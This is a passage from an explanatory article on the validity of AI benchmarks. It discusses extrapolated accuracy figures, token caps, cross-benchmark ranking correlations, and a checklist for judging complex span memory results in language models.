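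Two other details show why summarising a model in one number can mislead. Kaiser and colleagues estimated that accuracy would fall to 50 percent at 383 statements for GPT-5 and 357 for o3, but they extrapolated these figures from a fitted curve, as no puzzle had more than 250 statements. They also capped the text, including the model's reasoning, at 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the cap in 268 of its 350 longest puzzles, so its poor score there mostly reflects how many tokens it spent reasoning. Kaiser and colleagues caution that "cognitive load" in a model is only an analogy with the human kind.

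### A second test of the same ability

Even a carefully controlled test may measure something other than its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability did. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. The rankings from one widely used test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

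A researcher who claims that a complex span test measures a general ability should add at least two comparison tests. One should measure the same ability in another format, perhaps with places in a grid instead of letters and a different judgement between items. The other should measure a different ability in the same line-by-line format. If span scores correlate as strongly with the second test as with the first, the format or general capability is a more likely explanation than a shared memory ability. These comparisons need dozens of models, preferably from many families, since models from one family tend to resemble each other.

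### Checking a published result

Only 53 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. They suggest that researchers fill in a checklist, publish it as an appendix and explain every item they skip. For a complex span result, a reader can get a long way with these questions:

- Could the model still read the list when it had to recall it? If so, the score is not a measure of how much it can hold.
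- Did any model score perfectly at the longest set? Its limit is then unknown.
- How accurate was the model on the processing task, both alone and during the list?
- Could each model recall one item and answer in the required format?
- Is there a condition with filler of the same length, and one with the same equations to ignore?
- Could the model write before answering, and how many replies did the length limit cut off?
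- Did the ranking survive a change in wording?
- Are there confidence intervals, and do they reflect the number of sets and wordings?
- Did people take this version, with the same scoring rule and the same maximum score?
- Does the score agree better with another test of the same ability than with a different test in the same format?
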